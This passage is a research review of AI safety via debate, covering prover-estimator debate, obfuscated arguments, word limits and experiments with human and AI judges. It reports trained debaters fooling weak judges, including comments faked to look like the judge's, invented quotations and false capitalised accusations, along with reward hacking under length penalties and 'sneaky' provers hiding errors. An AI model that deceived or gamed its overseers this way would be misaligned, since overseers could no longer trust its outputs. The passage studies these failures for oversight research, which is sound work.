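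### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to restore the short exchange in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. In earlier protocols, Bob had to say which of Alice's sub-claims was false. Now Bob only has to say how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of those estimates is wrong. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the main question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer to the question is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward that is larger, on average, the more closely Bob's estimate agrees with Alice's answer.
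2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. If these new probabilities imply that Bob's earlier estimate was wrong in the direction Alice named, Alice gains points. If it was wrong in the other direction, Alice loses points.
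5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that one.
6. In the last round, a person judges the final sub-claim, and Alice gains or loses points according to how Bob's estimate compares with that verdict.

The possible rewards grow each round, so if Bob lies early and is caught later, he loses more than he had gained.

To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older kind of debate, Bob would pick one and be wrong nine times out of ten. Here he can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent and imply that the main claim is false.

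Alice now has to find an error in them. Suppose she picks a sub-claim at random and says that 90% is too low, and a person then judges the sub-claim. Nine times in ten it is true and she gains 0.1 points, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from not knowing where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth on average, without using vastly more computing power than Alice. But their bound on Bob's work rises steeply with the number of sub-claims per turn, because Bob may have to consider every combination of true and false sub-claims. Going from five sub-claims to ten multiplies the bound by about 65,000. They therefore assume that the number of sub-claims stays small and fixed however large the question is, a cap that protects Bob, the refuter, more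 than the judge.

The proof also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim it makes and that Bob has access to whatever Alice knows. Irving expects the second condition to hold if both are copies of the same model. If Alice is a different or stronger system, it might steer the debate in ways that Bob can't defend against. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so a system trained this way could still be wrong about a particular one.

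### Stable arguments

The most demanding condition is stability. An argument is stable if small errors in the sub-claims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Formally, if each sub-claim has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a fixed number. The smaller *ρ* is, the more stable the argument.

Suppose two-thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works, and the debate is about whether most sound studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of the total, would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. By contrast, if a mathematical proof needs all of its 100 steps, a 1% chance of error in each could make the proof certain to fail, so *ρ* is 100.

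Alice may lose with a correct argument if it is unstable, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting good arguments, which is safer than accepting bad ones but could make the protocol much less useful.

Beth Barnes, who had helped discover the obfuscation problem, argued that the protocol leaves the hardest part unsolved. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscation. A judge could always be safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are also long and delicate, and Barnes didn't think the protocol could do this for the original examples.

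Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. They prove that a stable version of an argument exists if its basic claims have enough independent evidence, since several pieces of evidence can outweigh one that turns out to be wrong. But the judge then needs some reason to think that the evidence is independent, which ten studies sharing a faulty dataset would not be.

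The original theorem also had a mistake in its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The new definition allows errors to grow by a factor of *ρ* at each level. It therefore no longer excludes arguments that need every step, but debating such an argument saves no work compared with checking the whole tree.

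### Objecting to fragile arguments

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice divides a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the conclusion depends too delicately on the sub-claims, Bob can demonstrate this and win immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim, and the debate continues from there until a person judges the last one.

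Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and that a majority is enough to establish it. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't really support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching the lie by picking a paper at random. But if Alice claims that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support it, one false claim is enough to create a false majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Bob can win by objecting that this argument is too fragile.

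For other kinds of argument, Bob can quickly calculate how often to pick each sub-claim to have at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of choosing a false one. Over *d* rounds, his chance of reaching a false leaf is at least 1 in *ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* equal to 4 and four rounds, that is 1 in 256, so running the debate about 1,180 times would give Bob a 99% chance of catching a lie. By comparison, the full tree would have 96 million leaves with 99 sub-claims per turn.

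In Li and colleagues' version of debate, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train.

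The repetitions also bring back some of the demand on the judge's attention. Judging one path is enough if Bob knows where the flaw is, but if he has to guess, somebody must judge the end of every path. A model trained to imitate the judge could do most of this judging, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. But the theory assumes the judge never makes a mistake. If a judge wrongly rejected one true claim in 1,000, an honest Alice would have about a 69% chance of losing at least one of the 1,180 debates. The judge could allow for this by comparing how often Alice loses with how often a liar would, but that would take even more debates.

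Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, where the only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask them or predict their answer. Finding a false leaf will always take roughly *ρ*^*d* such questions, whether the debaters or the judge ask them. Rules alone therefore can't make fragile arguments easy to refute, and researchers would have to use some regularity in how people judge, so that one answer helps to predict others.

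### Is an opponent necessary?

If debates save effort only when an argument can survive some errors, the judge might not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, criticise debate for assuming that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They design proofs in which a single system has to convince the judge.

These proofs work when a calculation is "robust", meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the human judgements in it are wrong. The system first commits to all its answers, so that it cannot change them later. The judge then checks a few at random, while other parts of the proof confirm that the system combined the answers correctly. If errors in up to 1% of the answers cannot change the result, a false result requires more than 1% of them to be wrong. A few hundred random checks would then almost certainly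 find a wrong answer, even among a million.

This condition is very close to stability. Li and colleagues note that a calculation that can tolerate a share *ε* of wrong answers has a *ρ* of at most about 1/*ε*. Their protocol is also more flexible. Bob can focus on the sub-claims that matter most, and Alice can divide the argument during the debate, whereas Chen and colleagues require the whole calculation to be specified in advance.

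Chen and colleagues suggest making calculations more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This removes random mistakes but leaves the ones that most people share. It also doesn't help when an argument depends on every step, as a long proof does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write any mathematical claims as proofs that a computer can check, so that the judge can focus on claims supported by a lot of imprecise evidence.

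## What have experiments with length-limited debates found?

Most debate experiments used a single length limit, so they can show whether debate helped the judge, but not whether a shorter or longer debate would have helped more. The few that varied the length suggest that the first critique brings most of the benefit. Further rounds helped some judges, made no difference to others and misled a few. In one training experiment, a word limit also seems to have kept the critic from winning simply by writing more.

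### Pixels, rules and quotations

The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, varied its limit and used pictures of handwritten digits instead of written arguments. Quanta Magazine describes one game in which two AI models saw the whole picture, and one argued that it showed a 5 and the other a 6. They took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model, which had to decide. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time after a debate, compared with 59.4% when it saw random pixels. With four, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. Cutting the limit by a third lowered accuracy by about 11 points without debate, but by less than four with it. This is encouraging for short transcripts, but the debaters could only reveal real pixels, while written arguments can include false claims.

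*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in late 2019 in which a team at OpenAI had people debate physics questions in front of non-expert judges. When dishonest debaters found a way to win, the team changed the rules. Some debaters avoided committing themselves, so the rules made both sides state exactly which claim was in dispute. Others framed the question misleadingly, so the rules let an opponent move the debate to which answer was better overall. Others used an ambiguous term and chose its meaning only after hearing the objection, so the team added cross-examination, which let opponents pin down what a debater had meant. A word limit would not have stopped any of these tricks, because an evasive answer can be very short.

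In the next two experiments, judges under time pressure did about as well without the arguments as with them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked judges about a passage they had not read in full and showed them one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. The debates may have been too short, or the judges too hurried, but neither study can separate these explanations.

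In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge decided when to stop. The questions were about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words (the length given in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*), which the human debaters had read but the judge had not. Each round had a limit on characters and on quoted text, and software checked that quotations were genuine. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. But judges probably stopped early when a question was easy, so these results don't show how they would have done if a rule had stopped them.

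Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models and fixed their main debates at three rounds. Again, only the debaters could read the story. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate, and model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

Much of this gain may come from the quotations, which give the judge evidence it would otherwise lack. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested mathematics, coding and logic questions, where the judge could see the same material as the debaters. According to the summary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate without hidden information was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly. Limiting quotations in the story experiments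 therefore also limits how much of the story the judge can read.

### Does another round help?

Khan and colleagues also ran debates of up to six rounds. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the accuracy of a weak judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell significantly after the second. Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater defending the wrong answer became more persuasive as the debate went on. They had chosen three rounds for their main experiments because that seemed the minimum for a reasonable exchange.

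In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained separate models for one-turn and two-turn debates about stories. Judges were equally accurate with both, although they saw less material in the one-turn debates. The exchange between debaters also added little. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time after a debate, 62.0% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and 56.7% after reading one consultant. On easy questions, judges did as well with two consultants as with a debate.

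The most detailed figures on debate rounds come from a different task, deciding whether a chatbot's reply to a manipulative request is harmful. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measures agreement with the correct labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Debate rounds | Agreement (kappa) | Cost of 10,000 judgements |
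|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

The first round produced about three-quarters of the total gain. The differences between three, four and five rounds are small enough that the peak at three may be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher (out of 100) with the critic than under consultancy. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and judges in those three pairings gave the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time.

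In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and debate did not help. Adding a critic also made these judges less likely to check the solution themselves. When one of them, gpt-oss-20B, reached the right verdict, it had checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time under consultancy but only 16–31% of the time in debates, where it mostly summarised what the critic had written. An extra argument can therefore take up a judge's attention without improving the verdict, even when the transcript is short.

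Rebuttals seem to matter more when a system has many chances to find an answer that fools the judge. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment had a model write many solutions to each problem and then favoured those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, this made the chosen solutions less accurate, because it favoured solutions with mistakes the judge missed. Adding a critique reversed the effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Both also helped on visual puzzles, but the rebuttal lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

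Arcadia Alignment also checked whether the extra rounds helped only because they added text. It gave the model writing the solutions extra thinking space equal to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs. This control makes the comparison unusually useful, but the main results cover only 28 questions, and the model that wrote the critiques had no private space to think.

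### Fifty words, 150 words or no limit

Few experiments have varied the number of words per turn. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, while training a model on competition-style mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, decided whether Alice's final answer was correct, and each role earned reward for winning.

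Bob could write up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward for going over. All three limits gave similar results. Together, the debate runs reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training with the true answers. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but later fell without one, as Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's.

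In preliminary runs with no word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and Bob soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long text, and now think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it. Having a limit therefore mattered a good deal. Its exact size between 50 and 150 words apparently did not matter, but each size had only one run with the standard instructions, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Alice's solutions had no word limit, so the experiments did not test equal limits for both sides.

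Kenton and colleagues then restricted the judge's effort by preventing it from reasoning privately and keeping its written judgement under 50 words. With this weakened judge, letting Alice rebut the critique made the verdicts more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge. This seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that a weak judge got worse with more rounds. One possible reason is that one debater in Khan's experiment always had to defend a wrong answer, whereas Alice defends whatever answer it has worked out and is often right.

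An experiment with a single length limit can still show that short debates are useful. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words, to keep the judges' attention. At 250 words a minute, a full debate takes less than two and a half minutes to read. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The share of people choosing the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Under consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

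Model judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall may be due to chance. We can't tell whether 50 or 300 words per turn would have worked better for either kind of judge.

### Do longer arguments still win?

Equal word limits make most sense if judges favour whoever writes more. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models on 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one about 2.8 times as long as the other. Llama 3.3 chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer 12 points more often. When the shorter answer left out some of the content, all five models chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

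*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found hardly any effect of length. Across 21 models, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. The sample included Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement with Soumik. But Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length, while Soumik kept the content the same. A judge may ignore length when one answer is clearly better but rely on it when the answers are otherwise equal.

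The newest language-model judges may even penalise padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded the better of two answers and found that five models from 2026 then chose it less often, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. The instructions told all of them to ignore length, but a judge in training might not get that instruction. There is less evidence about people, but Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work by Saito and colleagues in which models favoured long answers more than humans did.

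Equal word limits remove any advantage from length but not from other kinds of presentation. Four of Soumik's five models preferred answers with headings, bullet points and similar formatting to plain prose with the same content, by 40 to 76 points. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. A debate could avoid this bias by removing the formatting before the judge sees the text.

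Tone is harder to remove. Lukassen and colleagues tested "typed decision models", which are cheap judges that give probabilities instead of written verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language models from 2026 were also susceptible. The rewriting may have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect. The emotional tone also made judges less likely to choose the answer, so the result doesn't show that a confident debater would win.

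Kenton and colleagues' training runs give more direct evidence that debaters turn to emphasis when they can't use length. With 150 words, Bob began to use bold type and forceful language, and occasionally dominated the debate. Against the weakened judge, still under a word limit, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and put false accusations in capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI debaters also respond to a limit by writing more densely, as lawyers and student debaters have. Kenton and colleagues worry instead that 150 words are too few for a critic to explain a subtle error clearly.

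### Experiments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found the problem of obfuscated arguments in physics debates at OpenAI, which are the main experiments that produced real examples. They looked for rules that would defeat such arguments and did not measure how debate length affected them.

In most later experiments, an opponent could win without finding a hidden step. A debater who has read a story can quote the sentence that settles the question. A critic can refute a computer program by giving one input that produces the wrong output, without knowing which line is at fault. In competition mathematics, the critic can solve the problem again. Elasky and colleagues say that the usual analysis of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their debates, partly because it assumes a different structure.

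Kenton and colleagues found a related difficulty. Bob, the refuter, learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for correct classifications, but progress was slow when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He could often tell that an answer was wrong but struggled to show it. An obfuscated argument makes this harder because the refuter has no step to point to.

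Researchers have also begun to test prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory. Their result is a warning about putting the protocol into practice, but we can't infer from it what a length limit would do.

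The missing experiment would need false arguments whose flaw a strong model had tried and failed to find, mixed with sound arguments of similar length and style. Researchers could give judges debates of, say, 300, 1,200 or 4,800 words in total, split into two or six rounds. They would have to keep the refuter's computing power the same across these debates and vary it in a separate test. Otherwise longer debates might look better only because the refuter had more time to search. They should also record how long judges spend reading, since a shorter debate can take longer to understand.

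With human judges, such an experiment would be large. It would need about 360 judgements for each version of the debate to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Testing three lengths with two numbers of rounds would make six versions, requiring more than 2,100 judgements. By comparison, Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements across all their experiments.

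## Can AI debaters be charged for their arguments, or made to check them?

During training, the people who oversee a debate can charge an AI debater by subtracting points from its reward, the score that training tries to raise. Such charges should work well against flooding, but they won't work against an obfuscated argument whose flaw nobody can find, because liars then lose points no more often than honest debaters do. Rewarding debaters for arguments that are easy to check looks more promising, although charging for length can make arguments harder to check.

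The other remedies from peer review also have rough equivalents in a debate.

| Remedy in peer review | Equivalent rule in an AI debate |
|---|---|
| Submission fee | Each argument or word reduces the debater's reward |
| Bond | A debater stakes reward on a claim and loses it if an opponent refutes the claim |
| Reciprocal reviewing | Debaters check claims from other debates, or supply material that makes their own claims easy to check |
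| Desk rejection | A cheap filter removes some arguments before the judge reads them |
| Author interview | The opponent or the judge cross-examines the debater |

### A price for each argument

Suppose a debater earns one point for winning and loses 0.02 points for each argument it makes. An argument is then worth making only if it raises the chance of winning by more than two percentage points. Thirty weak arguments that each add one percentage point would gain 0.3 points and lose 0.6, so training would discourage them. A strong argument that adds 20 percentage points would still gain 0.18 points after the deduction.

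Submission fees sort papers badly when some authors value acceptance more than others or can't afford to pay. Neither problem arises when training AI debaters, because the overseer decides how much reward a win earns and a debater can't run out of reward.

However, a debater loses as many points for a sound argument as for a false one of the same length. At 0.02 points a step, a 50-step argument cancels out the reward for winning, even if it is correct and needs every step. Debaters might therefore learn to leave steps out.

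The overseer also has to decide where the charge goes. If neither debater receives it, the game is no longer zero-sum, and both may do better by saying very little. Giving it to the opponent keeps the game zero-sum, but lets Bob gain by asking Alice questions that need long answers. Witnesses in timed trials had a similar reason to stall when the clock ran against the lawyer questioning them.

Kenton and colleagues, in their experiments on debate training, penalized debaters only for words over the limit, in proportion to the excess. They asked the judge for eight separate verdicts and rewarded each debater with its share of the votes, so one extra vote was worth 0.125 points. Under such a rule, a debater gains by exceeding the limit whenever the extra words win a vote and the penalty for them is less than 0.125 points. The penalty works as a firm limit only if it is larger than anything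 the extra words could gain.

### Staking reward on a claim

A stake is well suited to deterring flooding because Bob can check each of Alice's claims separately. Suppose Bob's challenges lead the judge to condemn 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones. Under the bond condition worked out for authors, any stake between about 0.11 and 19 times the gain from a claim would deter false claims but not true ones. The judge would read only the claims that Bob challenges. Bob needs a stake too, or he could flood the judge with challenges.

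But Bob's stake can deter him from challenging an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice gives 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and Bob can't tell which. If he gains a point for a correct challenge and loses a point for a mistaken one, challenging a step at random loses him 0.998 points on average. So he does best by challenging nothing, even if he knows the conclusion is false.

Letting Bob object that there is a mistake somewhere doesn't solve this, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. The judge would then condemn sound and false arguments equally often, so a stake of any size would penalize both equally.

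Forcing Bob to challenge one step at random helps only slightly, like a judge's spot checks. If the judge always recognises the false step but also rejects 0.2% of correct ones, Alice would lose the stake on about 0.3% of false arguments and 0.2% of sound ones. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 39,000 debates of each kind, and a small bias in the judge could reverse it.

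### Probabilities instead of accusations

Bob has a better option in the prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed, where he estimates how likely each step is to be true. His estimates work rather like betting odds. If he gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true, Alice can't profit on average by betting against them unless she knows where the flaw is.

With odds like these, an honest Alice has very little to gain. Suppose every step is true but a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. When Alice bets that a step is true, she wins 0.001 points if the judge agrees and loses 0.999 if the judge doesn't. If the judge wrongly rejects 0.2% of true steps, Alice loses about 0.001 points per bet on average, despite being right. With ten steps and estimates of 90%, she would gain about 0.098 points per bet on average at the same error rate.

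This example covers a single bet. The full protocol has several rounds, and its proof assumes that the final human judgement is correct. Even so, the example suggests that, in practice, probabilities help an honest debater only when the doubt about each step is clearly larger than the judge's own error rate. That favours arguments with a few substantial pieces of evidence over long chains of steps.

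The protocol also gives the overseer a way to tell whether training has worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover with honest, stable arguments can earn at least a certain average reward. If the prover's average stays below that level, the overseer knows not to rely on its answers.

### When shorter means harder to check

Charging a system for words can lead it to leave out reasoning it needs. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model earned one point for each correct answer to a school mathematics problem and lost 0.005 points per token (a word or part of a word). After 50 steps of training, its average answer had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet its average reward had risen, because shorter answers reduced the length penalty by about 0.245 points per problem, while the extra mistakes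 lost it only 0.183.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested how shorter reasoning affects a reader. They trained three models on competition mathematics with three kinds of pressure on length:

- a fixed limit, after which the software cut the answer off
- a target length in the instructions, with a penalty for missing it in either direction
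- a bonus for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem

They then tested whether reading a model's reasoning on one question helped other models predict its answer to a similar one. In 11 of 15 cases, the reasoning was significantly less helpful after training. The target length made one model's reasoning about 70% shorter and roughly half as helpful. But the fixed limit shortened two models' reasoning by 42% and 29% without making it less helpful, and the bonus shortened one model's by 65% and made it slightly more helpful.

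Most of the loss came from the models answering less consistently. Before training, one model predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels, and its explanations reflected this. After training, its explanations still gave glucose as the main reason, but its answers no longer followed glucose levels reliably, which a judge who read only the explanations would not have noticed.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also gave the models misleading hints, such as a remark that most colleagues favoured a particular diagnosis. Another model could usually still tell from the shortened reasoning when a hint had changed the answer, unless the reasoning had been compressed very heavily. The damage depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original, so a 150-word limit might be harmless for one debater and severe for another.

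These experiments tested models' working notes, not arguments written to persuade a judge, but they still give some reason to prefer a fixed limit to a charge on every word. A fixed limit gives debaters no reason to shorten arguments that already fit, while a charge per word always rewards further cuts.

### Paying for arguments that are easy to check

Removing the penalty on length doesn't make arguments readable. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

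Kirchner and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. They now rewarded the large model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. After each round they trained a new verifier on both kinds. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. But according to OpenAI, the large model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when correct answers alone were rewarded.

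Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that a weak verifier can check, without changing the answer. The pair got 56.9% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. The single model may have scored lower partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The rewritten solutions tended to be shorter and better organised, though Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

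A debate could use the same arrangement. A debater would reason privately for as long as it needed, then submit a rewritten case and earn reward if a weaker system could verify it. For a software change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should supply enough tests to show that the code is probably correct, even if Bob doubts any one of them. Like reciprocal reviewing, this aims to reduce the judge's work by having the author do more.

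This should help against flooding because each claim would take less time to check. The evidence that it would help against obfuscation is weaker. Both teams used problems with known answers, so they could tell the verifier which solutions were wrong, which isn't possible in a debate whose answer is unknown. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky solutions also became subtler with training, and in a pilot study with some design flaws, people became worse at spotting the errors in them.

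The more literal version of reciprocal reviewing would make debaters check each other's claims. Two opponents in a zero-sum debate already have a reason to do this, so a requirement would add something only if it also covered claims from other debates. If every system had to check ten outside claims for each debate it entered, the supply of checking would grow with the number of arguments, as the supply of reviews grows with the number of proposals at the ALMA observatory.

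The overseer could plant known errors to make sure that systems do this checking. But that wouldn't test whether a checker would notice a flaw that nobody knows how to find, and ten checkers may be no better than one at finding such a flaw.

### Filters and cross-examination

A filter that takes little compute could remove repeated arguments, invented quotations and claims that contradict something the debater said earlier. This would reduce flooding, but an obfuscated argument would pass because each of its steps looks reasonable. Debaters could also learn to exploit the filter, since they may face it many thousands of times in training, which will reinforce whatever gets through. Journal editors face this danger much less. The overseer would need to send random samples of both accepted and rejected arguments to a full judge, to measure how often the filter makes mistakes and check whether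 debaters have learned to exploit it.

Cross-examination resembles what computer scientists call an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting its claim. The mathematical guarantees usually assume that the verifier checks the answers correctly and that an honest prover answers well. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when a person questions a language model, the person may check an answer incorrectly, and an honest model may answer a fair question badly. A poor answer is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, as it was when journals questioned authors about their papers.

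But an overseer can put the same question to a copy of an AI system that hasn't seen the debate, which no editor can do with an author. Prover-estimator debate does this in its last round, when Alice must give her evidence without seeing what Bob has said, so she can't adapt it to his estimates. Questioning a copy should expose a debater that changes its answers, but not one that repeats the same 1,000-step argument each time without knowing which step is false.

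### Who pays when a debater can be copied?

In training, the overseer sets the number of debaters and controls everything that reaches the judge. The software can cut a message off at 100 words, and no debater can open a second account. The overseer can therefore easily enforce limits that large research groups can evade at arXiv.

Penalizing one debater without affecting the other is harder, because the same model often plays both roles. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the helpful solver became less accurate towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with the sneaky one. A penalty for Alice's long arguments might likewise make Bob's criticisms too short.

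Once a system's weights stop changing after training, subtracting reward has no effect on it, so a charge has to fall on whoever runs it. ICLR similarly holds authors and reviewers responsible for what a language model writes for them, and requires them to disclose its use. They have money and reputations to lose, but a venue can hold them responsible only if it knows who they are.

Caps and free allowances depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same person, because anyone can run many copies of an AI system. If a person opens 1,000 accounts, a cap of 20 arguments per account allows them 20,000 arguments, and a fee waiver for the first submission, like IJCAI's, allows them 1,000 free submissions. A deposit of one dollar per claim is much harder to evade, since 20,000 claims require 20,000 dollars however many accounts they come from. Charges per claim therefore suit open settings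 better than caps per debater, but they again give richer debaters an advantage.

Rules about how people produce an argument are even harder to enforce in an open setting, because a venue can count claims and hold deposits but can't see what happens on someone else's computer. ICML found this when it barred some reviewers from using language models.

### Adding AI judges

Rationing would be unnecessary if judging were as cheap as arguing, and in money terms it nearly is. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) used 23,652 AI reviews, which cost about 1,380 dollars in total, or 5.8 cents each. According to *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), the journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days. At that rate, one such review for every submission would cost less than 600 dollars a year.

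TMLR announced an experiment of this kind in July 2026. Every submission gets one AI review alongside the usual human reviews. The AI review assesses only whether the work is sound, so human reviewers still decide whether the paper would interest readers.

Some evidence suggests that AI reviews are now very good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reports on 119 articles in a medical journal raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

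AI judges don't always give the same verdict twice. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a University of Auckland study in which several models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The steadiest model repeated its score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers, though scores usually stayed within a point. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that average accuracy varied widely between prompts but hardly changed between repeated runs.

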